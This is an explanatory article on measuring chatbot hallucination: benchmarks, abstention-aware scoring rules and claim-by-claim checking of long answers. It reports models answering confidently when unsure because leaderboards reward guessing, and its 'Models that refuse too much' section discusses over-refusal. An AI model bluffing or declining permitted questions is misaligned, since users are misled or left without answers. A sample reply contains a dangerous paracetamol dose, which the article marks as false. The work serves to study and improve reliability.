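# Testing the factual reliability of chatbots: benchmarks, monitoring after release and human review

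## What counts as a factual error, and what testing has to show

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots can state a wrong date as fluently and confidently as a correct one, so a reader who does not already know the answer gets no warning. Testing for factual reliability means finding out how often chatbots make such errors, on which questions, and whether anyone catches the errors before somebody acts on them.

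Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the user's input. Under that definition, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data has a problem of "factuality", not hallucination. The distinction is useful to developers because the two problems have different remedies. For example, teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge. The distinction is much less useful to testers outside the company, who usually cannot inspect the training data, and users will hardly care where a wrong answer came from. The wider definition is therefore better for testing.

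### Three ways of being wrong

An answer can conflict with a document that the user supplied, with the world, or with a source that the answer itself cites.

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give. The lease requires sixty days, but the chatbot answers thirty. That answer is wrong, although thirty days may well be normal in her city. It lacks groundedness, which requires every claim in an answer to be supported by the document or source that the model received or cites. A grounded answer can still be false, for example if it repeats a misprint in the lease.

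Errors about the world are harder to check, because there is no single document to compare them with. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know.

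The same researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, had earlier asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a Harvard dissertation of 2005, and Llama, Meta's model, gave an MIT one of 2007. Kalai's actual dissertation was written at Carnegie Mellon and dates from 2001, and none of the models gave its title. A student who copied any of the three answers into a bibliography would be citing a work that does not exist. A subtler error is to cite a real work that does not contain the claim. To catch it, someone has to read the cited page as well as check that the link opens.

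### How a chatbot is made

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large collection of text through a network and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next in the text. After many repetitions, the network, now called a base model, can continue almost any passage plausibly. The base model contains no table of facts, and pretraining favors true statements only to the extent that they are common in the text and fit its patterns.

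In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They show it examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people, or other models, rate highly. This removes many errors, including some popular misconceptions the base model picked up from the web. It can also teach the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Models often still guess after this training, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame the tests that developers train models to do well on, most of which give no credit for "I don't know".

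Search gives a model information beyond what its parameters retained from training. The software around the model fetches web pages or passages from a company's files and places them in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. The model can then draw on these documents to answer questions about recent events and obscure facts. This also makes the first kind of failure possible, because the answer may contradict a retrieved document.

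A model may fail to use relevant information in its prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates and ending with a fact that ruled one out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because training ties the phrase "special relativity" so closely to his name. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model configurations. Many of the errors persisted even when the model correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact, so a lack of knowledge did not cause them.

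A second set of 500 questions concerned everyday choices, similar to a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash fifty metres away, where the answer is to drive because the car has to be there. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%. Hu and colleagues designed these questions as traps and switched web search off, so the rates don't indicate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use. But they do show that a model can be given the decisive information and still follow a familiar association.

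*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists several limits of search: only so much text fits in the prompt, the ranking of search results is noisy, and the link between the retrieved text and the generated answer can be weak. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, the model must again either guess or abstain.

### Why clean training data does not prevent errors

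Some errors come from the training text, which contains mistakes, contradictions and outdated facts that a model can reproduce. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model can make errors even if its training text contains none.

The argument treats writing as a sorting problem. A base model assigns a probability to every statement it might produce, so it can also be used to sort statements, by calling those above a certain probability valid and the rest invalid. Suppose this sorter is tested on a mixture of half true statements and half random plausible errors. According to the theorem, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it sorts wrongly. Where the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, sorting is easy and the model seldom errs. Birthdays follow no pattern that can be worked out from a person's name, so a model cannot distinguish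 the right date from the other 364 if it was not in the training data.

The proof uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked about facts missing from its training data. If a naturalist has caught many species only once, the next catch will often be a new species, and the share of the catch made up of these singletons estimates the chance of that. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates the share of future questions that will concern facts that never appeared. This share is a lower bound on the error rate, so if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

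The "at least 20%" is a rounded version of the theorem, which holds with 99% probability and subtracts some small corrections:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of facts seen once, *E* the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), *N* the number of training examples, and *δ* a measure of miscalibration. With *s* at 20% and a hundred million examples, the second and third terms together subtract about two percentage points, leaving about 18% minus *δ*.

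The last term, *δ*, is the one that matters for a finished chatbot. It measures miscalibration, or how far a model's confidence differs from how often it is right. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its training score just by rescaling them. Post-training does not necessarily keep it there. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore constrains base models, and a developer can get below it by making the model abstain where the base model would have guessed. An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not account for prompts or abstention.

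The bound also doesn't cover every cause of error. Published books and articles get mentioned in many places, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are among the most notorious chatbot errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Models are also poorly suited to counting letters. In ten separate trials, one DeepSeek model answered "two" or "three" when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, and the question contained all the information needed to find it. Models process text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K), not letter by letter. A later DeepSeek model that first spelled the word out answered correctly.

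### Whether errors are inevitable

Other proofs reach the stronger conclusion that no language model of any kind can be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove this by diagonalisation. They number all the models that a program could list, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts.

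Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree about how much it matters in practice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, observe that an infinite set of questions can still be a vanishingly small share of the questions people ask. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any users would notice. They prove that the probability of error can be made as close to zero as one likes, given a suitable training method and enough good data. This result shows what is possible in principle and does not guarantee a low error rate for any actual training set.

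The more important objection to the proof by Xu and colleagues is that it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it allows only one correct output for each question. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that an admission of ignorance is not a false statement. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a stored list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, which shows that a model can avoid errors by abstaining.

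It may not be very useful, though. Bowen Xu also makes this point, arguing that a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if nobody told it the answer. Xu still thinks that some errors are unavoidable for any system that has to generalise to an open-ended world. Imamura (2026) states the trade-off precisely in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. No computer program can answer "yes" to every statement that a formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement the theory can refute, even if the program may abstain on everything else, so a program that never errs must sometimes decline a question that has a settled answer.

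The same trade-off appears in milder form with ordinary questions. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia, which is in most models' training data, and put them to models from 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined to answer 57% of the questions, answered 32% correctly and got about 12% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined only 4%, answered 53% correctly and got about 43% wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

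### What a test can establish

None of these theorems gives the error rate of any particular chatbot. That rate has to be estimated from a sample, since nobody can try every possible question. The estimate applies to a stated set of questions, and the rate changes with the set. The same model might get almost every country capital right and most birthdays from old obituaries wrong. A figure for how often a chatbot is wrong therefore means very little without a description of the questions behind it.

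A perfect score does not show that a model makes no errors. If a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, its true error rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service that answered a million such questions a day could be giving 3,000 wrong answers. The test cannot settle whether that is tolerable, because it depends on how the answers are used. A wrong acronym, for example, does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift.

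No single test can rule out errors, so chatbots have to be checked in more than one way. Before release, developers and outside testers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for grading the answers, to measure how often the model is wrong on those questions. After release, the operator monitors the chatbot by sampling and grading live answers to learn how often it is wrong on the questions people really ask, and whether that rate is changing. In human review, a person looks at a single draft answer, or takes over the question, and decides whether the answer is fit to use. Benchmarking can keep a bad model from being released, but the test questions may differ from those users eventually ask. Monitoring covers users' real questions, but usually after they have received the answers. Human review can catch an individual error before the answer is used, provided that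 the faulty answer reaches the reviewer and the reviewer notices what is wrong with it.

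## Short factual questions and the scoring of "I don't know"

The simplest way to measure factual errors is to ask questions with one short, settled answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and compare each reply with an answer key. Testers usually switch off web search, so the results show how much a model retained from its training and whether it can identify what it did not retain.

### Building a short-answer benchmark

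Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how Google built one such benchmark, FACTS Parametric, which has 2,104 questions. ("Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, the only place it can get the answers from.)

The researchers started with questions that many users had shown an interest in, then chose those on the least common topics, because popular topics tend to be easy. A language model filtered these questions, keeping those that asked for a single fact with one short answer that would not change over time. For example, "Who was US president in 1995?" qualifies because the date is fixed. The filter removed yes/no questions because a model can get half of them right by guessing.

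The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to generate a provisional answer to every question, and kept a question only if the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the answer. Most models' training data includes Wikipedia, so a model that misses one of these questions was probably trained on the fact but did not retain it.

The researchers then made the set harder by putting the questions, without search, to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) and keeping only the questions that all five got wrong. This delays saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The researchers chose open-weight models because filtering with GPT-5, for example, would have left only questions that GPT-5 gets wrong and made its score unfairly low. Because of the filter,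 a model's share of wrong answers is likely to be much higher on this set than on everyday questions.

Finally, three people from outside the company checked each question and answer. They had to search the web themselves rather than rely only on the page supplied. They rejected an answer if reliable sources contradicted it or disagreed about it, and they had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. If a question needed only a small correction, another checker reviewed the corrected version. Google published 1,052 of the remaining questions and kept the other 1,052 private so that developers could not train on them. One question asks for the boiling point of triphosgene (206 °C, though the key accepts anything from 203), and another asks who played the harmonica on the theme tune of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, GPT-5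 55.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 31%, but newer models have since replaced all three.

This kind of test derives from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), models were by then scoring near the maximum on older question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. GPT-4o and Claude each got fewer than half of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions right. OpenAI chose short answers because they are easy to grade, and left open whether a model that does well on them also gets its facts right in longer answers.

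Researchers still use SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues ran it in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each answered 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37%. Some answers in the original key were wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filters and corrects the original set to produce a successor of 1,000 questions, also meant for models without tools.

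### Why guessing pays

SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric both use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, to mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline figure for FACTS Parametric is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and people often quote SimpleQA results in the same way. Under this measure, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero.

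Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average if it answers and nothing if it abstains, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

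Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows how this affects a ranking. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

The same scoring can discourage developers from fixing the problem, because a fix could lower their model's place on an accuracy leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four models. They had each model answer twice, asked it whether the two answers agreed, and had it abstain if they did not. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the error share from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, the error share fell from about 44% to 14%, and accuracy from 49% to 42%. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors but lost accuracy.

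One could instead divide the correct answers by the number of questions attempted. Cheng and colleagues report this figure too, under the name attempted accuracy. It has the opposite fault, since a model can score 100% by answering only the one question it is surest of. They therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which works out as

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + questions attempted)

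GPT-5 scored 59.7 on this measure and OpenAI's earlier o3 scored 57.6, although o3 had higher accuracy (57.0% against 55.7%). GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, and o3 declined 1.9%.

F1 is an improvement, but it rewards weaker models for guessing at lower confidence, which users are unlikely to want. One more attempt, with probability *p* of being correct, adds 2*p* to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score only if *p* is greater than half the model's current F1. A model with an F1 of 60 gains by answering whenever it is more than 30% sure, while a model with an F1 of 20 gains whenever it is more than 10% sure.

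Many popular evaluations use scoring that rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine of them graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The ten included multiple-choice science exams (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repair (SWE-bench) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

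The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model marks replies to real users' requests out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

The survey covers only prominent tests, and some of the ten have little to do with facts. For example, it is unclear what abstaining would mean in a software repair task. One of the four leaderboards also belongs to a much larger collection that includes questions whose right answer is "I don't know". The general finding still seems sound, since these were the scores developers advertised.

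### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy in human exams is to subtract marks for mistakes. Say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to earn

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*, the confidence target. Solving for the penalty gives

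*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

So a tester who wants answers only when the model is more than 50% sure should charge 1 point for an error. For 75% the charge is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. With no charge at all, the target is zero and the score is ordinary accuracy. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint.)

A tester can get the same effect by giving 1 point for a right answer, partial credit *t* for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because they find the incentive easier to explain.

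The penalty for wrong answers can decide which of two models ranks higher. In the test by Bang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o is ahead of the more cautious Llama 3.1 405B if there is no penalty, but Llama overtakes it once the penalty reaches about 0.7 of a point per error.

The choice of *L* is a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the right penalty varies by use. Someone trying to remember the name of a film loses little from a wrong suggestion and may welcome a guess at 30% confidence, while a nurse checking a dose would want the chatbot to answer only when its confidence is far above 90%.

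### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs a benchmark whose main score includes a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers wanted to test knowledge that people use at work rather than the trivia common in earlier tests.

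Software based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the software narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also discarded a question about when a page of Python documentation was last modified, because that tests familiarity with the page rather than the subject. People only reviewed and validated the results.

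The model being tested has no search or other tools. It is instructed to give only the answer and that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering incorrectly, but it is not told the size of the penalty. A judge model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8. A reply of "25" is graded partially correct, and "28.0" is graded incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the reply is graded not attempted.

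Write *N* for the number of questions, *c* for the number of correct answers and *w* for the number of wrong ones. The benchmark's three measures are then:

accuracy = *c* / *N*

hallucination rate = *w* / (*N* − *c*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N*

The net score, called the Omniscience Index in the 2025 paper, runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so the confidence target is 50%. Partially correct answers and abstentions both count as zero.

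The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then answered the 10 declined questions correctly, its rate would rise to 100%, although it would be more useful and make the same number of errors. When comparing models, it is therefore best to look at accuracy alongside the hallucination rate.

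When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39% against 36%, but its hallucination rate of 81% lowered its net score. Larger models tended to answer more questions correctly, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The leader also varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

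Scores have risen a great deal since. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for a revised version with 3,000 questions, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the revision cannot explain the improvement, because it dropped questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

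Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its general ranking of models, which is a change from the leaderboards of mid-2025. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the overall index and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) another 5%, so bluffing now lowers a model's score in a mainstream ranking.

However, the index uses the hallucination rate instead of the net score, so it has the quirk described above. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. If one percentage point of those abstentions became correct answers, the accuracy component would add 0.10 points to its index score, but its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, which would subtract about 0.14. Its score would therefore fall slightly, even though it answered more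 questions correctly and made no additional errors.

### When the ranking reverses

Anyone can use the published figures to recalculate the scores for a different penalty. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so its error share is 12%. By contrast, Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a hallucination rate of 4%, among the lowest of any model. If its accuracy were, hypothetically, 48%, it would fail to answer 52% of the questions correctly and give a wrong answer to 4% of those, which is about 2% of all questions. It would decline or only partly answer about half of all questions.

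With a penalty of *L* points for each error, Claude scores 79 − 12*L* and Gemini scores 48 − 2*L*.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence target | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon (assuming 48% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 30 |

The two models score the same when 79 − 12*L* = 48 − 2*L*, which gives a penalty of 3.1 points. Claude is the better choice at lower penalties and Gemini at higher ones. The crossing point depends on Gemini's assumed accuracy. It would be about 4 points if Gemini answered only 40% of questions correctly, and about 2.4 if it answered 55% correctly.

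Claude tops the leaderboard, but its 12% error share gives it a negative score at a penalty of 9. If an error did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, someone who trusted its answers to these questions would have been better off with no answers. The questions are hard, and the same model would presumably do less harm on easier ones.

The calculation has a weakness, because neither model was told before answering that an error would lose nine points. Claude might be quite unsure of many of its wrong answers and withhold them if the instructions stated the penalty. Gemini might attempt more questions if the penalty were small. The table compares the two models under one set of instructions, and different instructions could move the crossing point or remove it.

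### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose to deal with this by stating the scoring rule in the question, as exam papers do. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know this when they decide whether to guess. The researchers call such questions "open rubric". They also want the rule added to the well-known benchmarks, because another specialised hallucination test would have little influence while the main leaderboards still rewarded guesses.

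They argue that stating the rule also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty for errors is secret, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and one that guesses more scores best under others, so developers can keep disagreeing about which penalty is right. If every question states its penalty, one model can score best under all of them by answering freely when the penalty is low and holding back when it is high.

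Models do respond to such instructions. GPT-5-mini had declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, but it declined only 1.5% when the researchers told it that abstaining would earn nothing and it should make its best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%, while its error share rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model attempted an additional 62% of the questions, and fewer than one in ten of those extra guesses was right, so it had good reason to decline them. It had originally ranked below o4-mini because it declined more questions, not because it knew less.

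Models can also decline too few questions. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidence targets of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, and all four declined more questions as the target rose. When told of a 1-point penalty, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 when the researchers applied the same penalty without announcing it. The other three models also improved. But all four still overestimated how often they were right, and at penalties of 3 and 9 points their scores were negative, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question.

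The remedy of answering twice looked better under open rubrics. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's average from 0.46 to 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. Kalai and colleagues report that it helped at every penalty, including zero, but at zero they changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result therefore shows that a developer can adopt some form of the technique without losing accuracy, but not that a model can abstain without lowering its score when errors carry no penalty.

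A more serious difficulty is that real users rarely state a confidence target. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions, with no rule attached, are closer to actual use. A model could learn to say "I don't know" when it is unsure and the prompt includes a scoring rule, but still guess when there is no rule. Open rubrics are probably most informative for a company that runs its own chatbot, because it can put a confidence target in the standing instructions that accompany every question and then test the model with those same instructions.

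### Models that refuse too much

One objection to penalties for wrong answers is that they favour models that refuse too much. A model that declined every question would be useless, yet its net score on AA-Omniscience would be 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. A misleadingly good hallucination rate is even easier to get. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with the third-lowest rate of all, at 8%, but this rate doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer.

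Jackson and colleagues reply that no model behaved this way. The most cautious one they tested still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. They also suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that refused everything would still score 0. The objection is also somewhat weaker now that models have improved, because the leader scores 67 and refusing everything no longer puts a model near the top.

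There is a better reply, which is that a zero for total refusal may be the right score. If an error really does as much harm as a right answer does good, then the 33 models with scores of zero or below in 2025 were no more useful on those questions than silence. A reader who finds that absurd probably thinks that errors matter less than that, or that refusals have a cost of their own. Both views are reasonable, and the formula can accommodate them. Whatever values someone assigns to a right answer, a refusal and a wrong answer, the confidence target is

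*t* = (refusal − wrong) / (right − wrong)

provided that a right answer is worth the most and a wrong one no more than a refusal. For example, if a right answer is worth 1, a refusal −0.2 because the user has wasted time, and an error −1, the target is 0.8/2, or 40%. Someone who worries about excessive refusal should therefore choose a lower target and keep the penalty.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends scoring each model across the whole range of targets, from zero upwards, rather than at a single target. Because every set of three values reduces to a single target, this covers all of them, and readers can look up the results that fit their own use. The paper also recommends reporting the abstention rate alongside the score, separately for each class of problem. Otherwise an unremarkable average could hide the fact that a model refuses nearly every medical question. Benchmarks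 should also include questions on which declining is the correct response.

A high abstention rate also does not prove that a model declines the questions it would get wrong, since it might decline at random. The paper therefore recommends asking the model how confident it is in each answer it gives, and checking those figures with a measure such as the Brier score, which is the average of (*q* − *x*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *x* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is right with probability *p* gets the lowest expected score by stating *q* = *p*, so it gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

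Measures of confidence cannot replace a count of errors. Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error, based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could answer every question wrongly, always state 0% confidence and have a calibration error of zero. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error without ever hallucinating. Many users ignore low-confidence warnings, so it is better for them if a model withholds an answer to which it gives 0% confidence.

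## Long answers, supplied documents and web search

Testers usually grade a long answer by breaking it into small statements and checking each one. An answer key that works well for a name or a date is little use for a page of advice on a tenancy dispute, which may contain forty separate statements, some right, some wrong and some impossible to check.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The method has four steps:

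1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each a single statement that someone could check on its own. It fills in whatever the sentence took for granted, so "She won it in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911".
2. Software retrieves evidence for each claim, usually by searching the web.
3. A judge model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it as supported or unsupported.
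4. The tester works out the supported share, also called precision:

precision = supported claims / claims checked

Two earlier systems, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024), made this the standard approach. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE has a model write a Google query for each claim, look at the results and use them to write another query. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

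SAFE's weakness is that it gets only snippets, the few lines of text a search engine displays under each link. A snippet is often enough to check where somebody was born, but it is unlikely to include a figure from a table deep inside a report. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim because no snippet contained the relevant passage, or accept a false one because a snippet was ambiguous. In one case, it rejected a claim about how certain hypothetical particles affect a rare decay because the snippets described the cited review article only in general terms, while a judge with the full text found the relevant passage.

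LongFact, the question set published with SAFE, has also become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 models get only about 1% of their claims wrong on it, even without web search.

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels claims as supported, unsupported or, when the web evidence is inconclusive, undecidable. How testers treat the undecidable claims can change the score a lot. An answer with seven supported claims, one unsupported and two undecidable has a precision of 70% if the undecidable claims stay in the denominator and 87.5% if they don't.

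### What the supported share misses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take paracetamol for a headache, and it replies:

"Paracetamol relieves pain and lowers a fever. Americans call it acetaminophen. Pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Adults can take two 500 mg tablets every two hours." The last sentence of this sample answer is false and dangerous, because adults should wait at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours.

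The reply contains five atomic claims, because the first sentence makes two. The first four are true, but the last is false because adults should wait at least four hours between doses and take no more than eight such tablets in 24 hours. Precision is therefore 80%, but anyone who followed the advice day and night would take three times the maximum daily dose and could suffer serious liver damage.

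The chatbot could raise its precision score without making the reply any safer. Adding five harmless true statements, such as "paracetamol also comes as a syrup", would raise precision to 90%. Giving only the first sentence would raise it to 100%.

Precision also takes no account of what the reply leaves out. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so people can take a double dose by accident, and the reply doesn't warn them. To measure omissions, testers need a second figure, recall:

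recall = necessary facts included / necessary facts

Somebody therefore has to list the necessary facts in advance. For this question, the list might consist of the maximum dose, the minimum interval, the warning about cold remedies and advice on when to see a doctor. The reply gives none of these correctly, so its recall is zero.

Even together, the two figures give every claim equal weight. Some benchmarks deal with this by failing the whole answer if it contains a single unsupported claim. This test is much harder for long answers to pass. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has only a 36% chance of containing no unsupported claims.

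### HalluHard: does the citation support the claim?

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests whether a model's citations support its claims over several turns of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The researchers wanted questions that depend on little-known details. Half of the questions on research papers, for example, come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

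After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim. The judging software extracts the claims that have citations, then searches for the sources and downloads the full text, including PDFs. It searches up to five times per claim, stopping when a language model decides that the evidence is sufficient.

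The judge model then checks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and separately checks whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA, the set of short questions described earlier, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, so the claim passes the first check, but it fails the second because SimpleQA uses questions whose answers should not change over time.

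For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, where models seldom cite sources, it is the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, function or installation command. These were the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5:

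| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a great deal on average, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal cases, and Claude did slightly worse with it on programming. Both models date from late 2025 and have since had several successors, so the pattern is now more informative than the exact rates.

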